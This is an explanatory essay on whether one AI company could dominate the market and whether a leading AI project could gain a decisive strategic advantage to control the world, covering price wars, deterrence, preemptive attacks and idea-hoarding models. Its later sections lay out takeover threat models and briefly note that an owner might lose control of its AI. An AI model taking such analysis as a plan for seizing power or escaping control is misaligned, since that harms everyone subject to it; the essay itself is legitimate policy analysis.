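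The June order seems to have started a similar search. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the transformer paper and now runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States would not use this leverage. Gomez has an interest in saying so, because Cohere sells to customers who want AI they can control. Heather West's remark that some buyers prefer Chinese open-weight models because they fear new American restrictions is better evidence, though it doesn't show how many have switched.

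Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter after the order, which gives no sign of a mass departure. But that total could hide losses abroad, and large businesses need months to replace a model they have tested and approved. Replacing a model is still much easier than opening a mine. Once a foreign bank has moved from Claude to an open-weight model on its own computers, another such order wouldn't affect it, and Washington can't win it back just by promising not to issue one.

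## Whether one company will dominate the market for AI

A bank that uses Claude can switch only if another company sells a model that is about as good. If one company served nearly the whole market, its customers would lose that option, and the company could probably keep far more of AI's value than innovators usually do. In market tipping, a lead reinforces itself until one firm serves nearly everyone, as Google does in search.

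### The case for concentration

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) starts with costs. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, and training costs the same whether the model has one customer or a hundred million. Answering one more question costs very little by comparison. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and spending on frontier models had been roughly tripling every year.

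An AI company's average costs fall as it grows, which economists call economies of scale. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent (these numbers are invented). A company that sells 1 billion answers has an average cost of $1.01 per answer. A company that sells 100 billion has an average cost of two cents, so it can charge a price that would ruin its smaller rival. The same model can write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so a company can serve many industries after paying for training once.

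Newcomers also need chips, data and researchers, all of which are hard to get. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips, according to one estimate from early 2024. Developers were running out of good public text, and 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, while Google and Meta could train on data from their own platforms. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

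Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Once a cloud company has its own model, it could put competing developers that rent its computing at a disadvantage. A model developer could do the same to its customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes how a company that sells both a model and a coding assistant could give rival assistants slower answers or a worse place in the queue. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, and the company could blame a shortage of chips or a safety rule.

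Online platforms are the precedent for a market tipping toward one or a few companies. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to economies of scale, network effects, the use of customers' data to improve products, and customers' reluctance to switch. AI has strong economies of scale but weak network effects, since ChatGPT doesn't become much more useful to one person when another joins. Data from users does help improve AI models, although Korinek and Vipra say it is not the main source of improvement.

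Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that a market of a given size can support, but they need not leave only one, because the market is growing too. Suppose developing a frontier model costs $10 billion a year, and customers together pay $40 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. The market can then support at most four developers. If the development cost triples while the $40 billion only doubles, it can support at most two.

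### A price war between equals

If their products are identical, even two companies may be too many for either to make a profit. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described how, when customers buy from the cheapest seller, sellers undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Korinek and Vipra thought that AI in 2024 was close to this kind of price competition. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 18 months.

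Suppose companies A and B each spend $10 billion to train equally good models that become obsolete after a year. Customers want 2 billion units a year, where a unit is a million tokens. They will pay up to $12 per unit, and serving a unit costs $2. All of these numbers are invented.

| Step | A's price | B's price | A's result after training costs | B's result after training costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
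| They split the market | $12 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| A undercuts B | $11 | $12 | $8 billion profit | $10 billion loss |
| B undercuts A | $11 | $10 | $10 billion loss | $6 billion profit |
| The price war ends | $2 | $2 | $10 billion loss | $10 billion loss |

Both companies keep cutting their prices below the level that would cover training, because they have already spent that money. If both charge $5, each takes in $3 billion more than its serving costs. A company that cuts its price to $4.90 wins every customer and raises that to $5.8 billion.

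Fierce competition can end in a monopoly. If B's investors refuse to pay for another model the following year, A can charge everybody $12 and make a profit of $10 billion. That profit may not attract a newcomer, who would have to spend $10 billion and could expect another price war.

Both companies can survive if their models are good at different things. Suppose half the customers are programmers who value A's model at $12 a unit and B's at $2, while the other half are novelists with the opposite tastes. A could win over the novelists only by charging less than $2, which would lose money. So both companies charge $12 and recover their costs.

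The market could also become a commodity business, like wheat or electricity, in which buyers don't care who the seller is. If someone releases an equally good open-weight model, any data center can serve it for about $2, and nobody recovers $10 billion from selling access. New models then have to come from organizations with another reason to pay for them. In 2023, Meta gave away its Llama models because they were too weak to sell and its income came from advertising. But Arena lists Meta's later model, Muse Spark 1.2, as proprietary, at $3.50 per million tokens.

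A shortage of chips can also stop the price war. If A has only enough computing capacity to serve 1 billion units, it gains nothing by attracting B's customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes this constraint in its model of the industry, where prices rise steeply as companies approach the limit of their capacity.

### How close the leading models are

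Bertrand's argument needs products that are nearly identical, and Arena's chess-style ratings give one way to check. The Elo formula converts the gap between two models' scores into the chance that a voter prefers A's answer:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Here Δ is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives about 91%. In September 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o had 1316 points and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had 1300, a gap of 16 points, which gives about 52%.

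| Date | Leader | Other model | Gap | Leader's expected votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | ChatGPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 16 | 52 |
| September 2024 | ChatGPT-4o (OpenAI) | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 50 | 57 |
| September 2024 | ChatGPT-4o (OpenAI) | Original GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 130 | 68 |
| November 16–22, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 16 | 52 |
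| November 16–22, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 21 | 53 |

The 2026 scores come from ITHome, which gives a margin of error of ±10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon, so its lead over Muse Wonder may be smaller than it looks.

Competition arrived quickly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of that year. By September 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Its rise shows that a newcomer with enough money could reach the frontier, though few startups have a founder like Elon Musk.

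GPT-4's lead is still the longest on Epoch AI's capability index. xAI has dropped out of Arena's top ten, while Anthropic has risen and Meta has returned with better models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the gap between Arena's leader and its tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled, so the gaps did not shrink just because the same few companies released more models.

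Two models can still have different strengths when one has a 52% chance of beating the other. If one won every vote about programming and the other won every vote about poetry, the overall result could be close to 50%. Raman and colleagues found a mild version of this. Relative to their overall strength, Google's and Meta's models did better at creative writing and worse at coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had a different pattern. Some of these strengths lasted for years, though developers have recently become less specialized.

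### What customers do

If models were identical, customers would abandon any seller that charged more than the others. The best public evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter's records along with data from Microsoft's cloud business.

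The supply of AI models looks very competitive. During 2025 the number of model makers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. Models as good as the best ones of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper.

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they consistently accounted for less than 30% of the tokens used. In Bertrand's market, where customers buy the cheapest of several identical products, they would have accounted for nearly all of them. Customers must care about something the test scores miss, such as reliability. When Anthropic released a new Claude Sonnet model, it took customers mainly from older Sonnets and had little effect on other companies.

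*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model with a 10% lower price had only 0.5–0.7% more usage. This is weak evidence that customers ignore prices, because the expensive models are often better. Demirer and colleagues ran a fairer test using open-weight models, which several companies may host, by tracking daily usage when one host changed its price. A 10% cut brought that host a little over 10% more usage. Customers did respond to price, but far fewer switched than Bertrand's argument predicts, even though the hosts were selling the same model. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, however, and customers may respond more over several months.

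Most customers also rely mainly on one model. About half of firms used more than one model in a given month by mid-2025, up from about a quarter two years earlier. But most of those firms sent over 90% of their work to a single model, and some of the rest may have gone to other models from the same supplier. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly experimenting. Even so, a firm that has tried a rival's model on 5% of its work knows roughly what it would lose by moving the other 95%, which limits how much its main supplier can charge.

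Usage has spread out since then. Raman and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of developers on OpenRouter, which equals the actual number if all have the same share and is lower if a few dominate. This number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing to switch than other customers, because the service exists to make switching easy.

Prices for frontier models have fallen, but they still differ between companies. According to ITHome, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Their predecessors each cost $10 and $50. The identical cuts suggest that the two companies watch each other closely. Google charges only $2 and $10 for Gemini 4 Carbon, but this has not forced Anthropic or OpenAI to match it.

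### Commodity or natural monopoly

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), published in March, makes the strongest claim that models are becoming a commodity. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $500 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. OpenAI then used less computing power for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's. Grogan concludes that training a huge model no longer protects a company from competition, and that the profits will go to companies that build applications on top of models.

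DeepSeek's cost figure covers only a final training run and leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips, so it is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-5 doesn't show that frontier AI has become cheap either, since OpenAI put more effort into later stages of training. Anthropic's rapid growth since March is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies like it are past their peak.

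Grogan's argument is stronger for work that doesn't need the best model. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that makes a popular tool for building websites, published test results for 17 models on programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% of its 63 runs and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 90%, a difference of about one run. The small open-weight model GLM 5.3 Flash succeeded in 83%, the same as xAI's Grok 4.6. Arena lists GLM 5.3 Flash at 21 cents per million tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $40, about 190 times as much. Arena voters would be expected to prefer Fable 5 to GLM 5.3 Flash about 54 times out of 100.

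Zhang and Zhang predict nearly the opposite. In their model, a better AI attracts more users, whose conversations provide data for improving it further. A company's stock of useful data, D, changes at the rate ηQ − μD, where Q is how much people use its AI, η is how much useful data each use provides, and μ is how fast data goes stale. If η is large enough compared with μ, any small lead between otherwise equal companies grows into a monopoly.

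They also simulate four equal companies, one of which starts investing 50% more in research and has nearly the whole market within five years. But the other three keep their old investment policies even as they lose nearly all their customers. Real companies respond to competitors, as OpenAI did in August 2024 when it released an improved model within a week of losing first place to Google.

There is also a problem with the mathematics. Zhang and Zhang give this condition for a single winner:

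(ηQ / μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

The second term measures how strongly customers prefer better models when there are N companies, and the third measures how much data improves a model. But the derivation assumes a steady state in which the stock of data is constant, so ηQ equals μD and the first term is 1 whatever η and μ are. The condition therefore doesn't depend on the ratio that is supposed to decide the outcome. With the paper's baseline values, the left side is about 1.58 and δ₂ is 0.6, which would mean monopoly, but Zhang and Zhang describe that baseline as below the threshold.

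Data feedback could still lead to monopoly, but this model doesn't show that it will. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data feedback can also help companies that are behind. If a developer learns much more from its first million conversations than from the next million, a laggard learns more than the leader from the same amount of new data. This is consistent with Raman and colleagues' finding that when a developer was 10 points further behind in an Arena category, its next models typically improved by 4.8 points more. They do not show why, and developers may be putting more effort into their weak categories.

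ChatGPT has the most users of any chatbot, but OpenAI leads neither Arena nor the Intelligence Index. This is the simplest evidence against a strong data effect, which should have OpenAI pulling away from its rivals. A programmer's long session with Claude may contain more useful data than a request for a recipe, but then having the most users would not be enough to pull ahead.

### If AI does the research

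Korinek and Vipra think AI that speeds up AI research could also favor the company with the best model, perhaps much more than user data does. Its lead would grow with each new model, as long as progress didn't become harder too quickly and rivals couldn't copy the results fast enough to keep up.

This would change the price war. Suppose A's model becomes worth $22 a unit to every customer while B's is still worth $12. B cannot charge less than $2 without losing money on each sale, and at that price its customers gain $10 a unit. A can offer them slightly more than that by charging just under $12. It then takes the whole market and makes nearly $10 billion after paying for training. Easy switching no longer protects B, because it now helps customers leave for A.

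The leader might not try to win customers. Chips used for research cannot serve customers at the same time, so a company that expected an intelligence explosion might keep its best model to itself and accept a smaller share of the market. Rivals could also use the model for their own research if the company sold it. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools, though they accept that safety may sometimes require the opposite.

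So far there is little sign that one company is pulling far ahead. AI already does more of the work of building its successors, as Amodei wrote, yet different companies keep taking first place on the Intelligence Index. That is some evidence that AI's help with research is still producing only a weak feedback effect, or that several companies benefit from it about equally. The rankings provide little evidence about unreleased models.

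### What would settle it

| Observation | One dominant company | Several different companies | Commodity business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit margins | High at one company, losses at the rest | Healthy at several | Close to zero for everyone who trains models |
| Prices of the best models | Low at first, then higher once rivals leave | Different for different strengths | Close to the cost of computing |
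| Customers' suppliers | One, with no good alternative | Several, for different jobs | Whichever is cheapest that day |
| Entry | Big developers stop training frontier models | A few newcomers with new strengths | Many newcomers, none earning much |

Anthropic is roughly breaking even and OpenAI seems to be losing money. Competition may have destroyed their profits, or they may be spending heavily in the hope of dominating later, so current margins don't settle the question. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell in the third quarter. A few more falls like that would favor the commodity view, especially if the company were not also spending more on research.

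Price cuts are ambiguous too, because a company that hopes to become a monopoly also starts by selling cheaply. A price increase soon after a major rival gave up would be much better evidence of tipping. It also matters whether customers send large shares of their work to different AI companies or only run small trials.

Companies can still enter the market easily below the frontier. In November, PYMNTS reported new low-cost models from Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu, and Baidu published its model's parameters. At the frontier, exits matter more than entry. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs were an important reason for these deals, but none of the three developers was a leader.

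For now, the market for the strongest models is best described as divided among several companies, and much of the market for weaker ones is already close to a commodity business. One company would be much more likely to dominate if OpenAI, Google or Anthropic stopped training frontier models because it could no longer afford to.

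## Decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough to dominate the world

A company that served the whole market for AI would still have to obey the law. In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models. The strongest claims about the AI race concern a winner that nobody could force to obey such an order.

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a "level of technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The advantage depends on how strong everyone else is at the time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

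In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had already defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and who gets which territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that people everywhere followed and enforced on each other. A world government would not count if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

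A decisive strategic advantage is a lead held by one contestant, while a singleton is a way of organizing the world, and either can exist without the other. A country could have the advantage and leave its rivals alone. Countries could also form a singleton by agreement, perhaps after a terrible war, without any of them getting far ahead. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both grew out of world wars.

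| Position | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market leadership | Serving most of the customers | Google in search |
| Power to destroy | Killing huge numbers of people in another country | North Korea |
| Military superiority | Winning most battles | The United States against North Korea |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Taking control of the whole world, whether or not the holder does so | None so far |
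| Singleton | Making the final decisions for the whole world | None so far |

Very powerful AI would not automatically give anyone this advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a world in which copies of one AI program are together far more capable than humanity. If those copies worked for many governments and companies, no government or company would dominate the others. New technologies usually spread this way.

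### The argument for an advantage

The case that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage comes mainly from Bostrom's book and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner applied it to the United States and China in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence could do the work of scientists and engineers, and its owner could run enormous numbers of copies. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
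2. The leading project would be well ahead of the next one. In Bostrom's historical examples, the gap was between a few months and a few years. If progress keeps accelerating, a project that takes off just after the leader may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.
3. The leader could turn better technology into control over its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.
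4. No rival would stop the leader before then.

The argument also assumes that the owner keeps control of the AI, which may not happen.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that better technology can be decisive is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed that army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

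Whether a lead would be decisive depends on the speed of progress. If a century of progress takes ten years, technology is advancing ten times as fast as normal. A lead of two or three years is then worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, as in the Gulf War, but a lead of six months is worth only five years. For six months to be worth 25 years, progress would have to be 50 times as fast as normal. The six-month case matters because the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion.

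The Gulf War illustrates military superiority better than it illustrates domination. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. When the United States overthrew him, it spent years struggling to control a much weaker country. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so it could not threaten to destroy an American city in return.

### Defeating the threat of retaliation

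Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvements. It would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. They point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China, but it is not willing to lose a major city in the process.

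A leader could try to remove that threat by destroying the other side's weapons before launch, disabling the systems that control them, or shooting down missiles in flight. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors, autonomous machines and mass-produced defenses to make this possible.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would let one country dominate a nuclear-armed rival, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country can keep nuclear weapons on submarines, trucks and aircraft and in underground stores, and an attacker has to deal with all of them at about the same time. As an invented example, suppose the country has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all,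 and on average two survive.

The attacker can't rehearse either. An AI can play millions of practice games of chess, but nobody can run a realistic test of a surprise attack on China's whole arsenal. If a superintelligence put the odds of success at 99%, a president would have no good way to check the figure.

Meanwhile, the other side can respond by building decoys, moving its weapons unpredictably, disconnecting its control systems from outside networks, and finding ways to deliver weapons without missiles. Many of these measures don't require advanced AI.

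North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal gives. The country has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, and the United States has thousands more warheads. Yet the United States can't safely invade and hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and few governments care about anything more than their own survival.

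Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key limit on what even a very advanced country can impose on its adversaries. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of that interview, this would hold even if a first strike were 95% effective. China has at least 600 warheads, so about 30 would survive.

The best reply to Fearon is that countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their weapons. If the United States had had a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. If AI automated military research, a similar gap could open faster than a country can build submarines to protect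 its weapons.

Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed until the other side adapted, but he doubts that many leaders would take the gamble. He also complains that arguments about AI turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because somebody can always imagine another power for the AI to have. The complaint is fair, but a superintelligence might well do things that nobody has imagined. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

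Fearon's argument is strong if the lead is moderate, but much weaker if the lead is very large and arrives suddenly. Even partial success for the leader would be dangerous. LawAI warns that if AI began to undermine deterrence, countries would take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate.

Nuclear weapons also protect only some countries. Nine have them, and the rest depend on allies or their own conventional forces. Fearon expects advanced AI to help its owner against countries without nuclear weapons, and sometimes in disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A leader could therefore gain a lot of power over much of the world without being able to dominate all of it. And nuclear weapons do not stop a rival from becoming far richer, which is another possible route to dominance.

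### How far ahead a leader has to be

Even without nuclear weapons, a superintelligence that could defeat today's armies might not defeat the armies it would actually face. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the levels of AI capability, starting with today's best AI at level 1. There may be no level N that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, including a rival at level N − 1, though supporters of racing seem to imagine one. An owner of level-30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15 but not a rival at level 29.

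By the time somebody has level-30 AI, the runner-up will also have better weapons and computers than today's. Its own AI may find and repair most of the security holes that the leader's AI would exploit. This is easy to miss because people usually compare superintelligence with today's weapons and computers.

Suppose a leader needs to be 15 levels ahead of its closest rival to dominate the world, and the rival is three months behind. If AI advances by one level a month, the leader is only three levels ahead. At five levels a month, the same three months would be enough. A short lead could therefore be decisive, but that depends heavily on whether there is an intelligence explosion and whether the lead survives copying and theft.

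A leader also has to turn its AI's ideas into working equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at the history of earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength comes mainly from having large numbers of the most important weapons, which have to be built. Fearon adds that armies then need to learn how to use them. Hacking is an exception, because software does not need a factory. But Fearon expects damage to an enemy's control systems to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to follow up with physical force.

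The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different problem in a comment published with Grace's summary. A small group with better technology usually falls behind because the rest of the world does so much more research. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

That objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2014 because the leading companies are much bigger. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about $70 billion. By Christiano's method, it would need to become roughly 140 times as productive, or somewhat more because the world economy has also grown. That is still an enormous increase, but far smaller than 10,000-fold, and a government project could start with even more money.

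### Attacks before the lead matures

A country that expects a rival to dominate it has a strong reason to act first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that such a country might sabotage the leader's AI program or bomb its data centers, and that no leader can currently be sure of preventing either. The leader's promises of good behavior would not help much. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

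Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If rivals can spy on its project, they can steal its methods and keep up. If they can't spy on it, they have more reason to attack. They might choose a limited attack, using hackers or conventional weapons, in the hope that the leader would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war.

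Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could defeat nuclear retaliation, a government might start a war out of fear that one could.

The historical record is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and decided against it. But in June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Limited attacks on a nuclear power evidently do not always escalate, although a rival would be unwise to count on that.

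An attacker also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. Satellites can easily spot a new data center, but not a better algorithm running on the same chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments see what was going on. It is hard to imagine a company or government aiming for that level of security.

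People disagree about whether the threat of attack would discourage racing. A commentary from the Lowy Institute says that if the winner takes everything, both countries will race even at a high risk of catastrophe, because each fears certain defeat more. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same fears should make both prefer to hold back. Each side of this argument has a different game in mind, and higher numbers mean better results for a country:

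| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Trust dilemma, from Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma to describe the view they oppose. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing, whatever the other country does. In a trust dilemma, it does better by racing only if the other country races too.

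The threat of attack could turn the first game into the second. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 if nobody interferes and 0 if the rival attacks. Once the chance of an attack is above 25%, racing alone is worth less than the 3 that a country gets when both hold back. The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate why the likelihood of an attack matters. In both games, though, a country that expects the other to race should also race. Katzke and Futerman's solution therefore works only if each country can check that the other is holding back.

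### What a country would do with its lead

Barnett and Scher list converting a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from getting the lead. The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised the same problem in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* by asking what a country would do with a short lead. Gwern argues that counting on the AI to think of a plan is no help if the only plans that would work are ones the country is unwilling to carry out. The people who argue for racing also may not be the ones who decide whether to carry out such a plan.

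Gwern's example is the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. In theory this might have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it. In 1946 it proposed instead that an international authority control atomic energy and that the United States give up its bombs once the controls were working. This would have been a step toward a singleton by agreement. The Soviet Union refused, and it tested its own bomb three years later.

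The United States may not have had a decisive strategic advantage in those years, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived a devastating German invasion. But it had a technology that no rival could match, and it used its lead neither to dominate the world nor to get a lasting agreement. A country that reached AGI first could easily end up in the same position, having gained little from its lead by the time its rival caught up.

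IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a country could keep its lead from running out, which would answer Gwern's question. If the lead were large enough, the country could interfere with its rivals' AI development and build up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage while they were stuck. But if a rival had nuclear weapons, those weapons would still work when the leader attacked the rival's AI program. Unless the leader could attack secretly, it would first have to defeat the threat of retaliation, and it might have only a year or two to do both.

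## Whether the leader's advantage grows or shrinks

A leader with only a year or two to act would be in a much stronger position if its lead grew by itself. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this could happen without any sudden leap in AI. He assumed that AI would change the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

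### Why a short lead might be enough

Kokotajlo noted that the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. In the industrial age, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world, but no country ever got that far ahead.

Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, reasoned that faster progress shortens the lead a winner needs. If progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times faster, less than four months would be. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and he thought an AI company could keep one. Britain tried and failed to keep its new machines secret during the Industrial Revolution, but many more secrets leak from a whole economy than from a single company. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan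 Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies stop sharing their discoveries and rely on money from investors or governments. Spying, sales and leaks might cut the leader's head start from a year to six months. But with progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial age, a six-month lead would equal 5 to 50 years of progress at the old rate.

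### Ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a clock-time lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current position.

Suppose company A has made 90 discoveries that company B lacks. If B gains 30 discoveries a year, it is three years behind. If everyone speeds up tenfold, B gains 300 a year and is less than four months behind, with the same 90 discoveries to make up. A would need a lead of 900 discoveries to stay three years ahead.

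Those 900 discoveries also equal 30 years of progress at the old speed, and Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead was enough for dominance. So a company with an ordinary three-year lead has to make its lead in ideas ten times as big to dominate, and can't just wait for the world to speed up.

Whether the leader can do that depends on how many ideas it shares with its rivals. In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use, and it can either hoard a new idea or let everyone have it. If every project hoards everything, the leader pulls further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time stays the same. If two companies double their ideas every year and one is a year ahead, the leader might have 200 ideas when its rival has 100. Four years later, the leader has 3,200 and its rival has 1,600. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 1,600, but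 the leader is still exactly one year ahead.

Kokotajlo compares the leader and a rival to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car always passes a given point three seconds after the first. If the leader gets only 10% of its new ideas from its own research and 90% from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader may still gain a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

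The leader's share of all progress therefore matters a great deal. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the world makes 300 discoveries a year after the speedup and the leader starts 90 ahead. The leader keeps all its discoveries secret, its rival keeps 20 a year secret, and the rest are public.

| Leader's share of discoveries | Leader gains per year | Rival gains per year | Lead after three years, in ideas | Lead after three years, in clock time |
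|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 280 | 270 | 120 | 5 months |
| 30% | 280 | 210 | 300 | 17 months |
| 60% | 280 | 120 | 570 | 57 months |

The leader gains 280 ideas a year in every row, so making a bigger share of the discoveries helps it only because its rival gets fewer ideas. To restore the three-year lead it had before the speedup, the leader would have to make almost half of the world's discoveries and keep them all secret.

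Kokotajlo still thinks one project could become dominant, for several reasons:

- Research might be very concentrated. If a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough.
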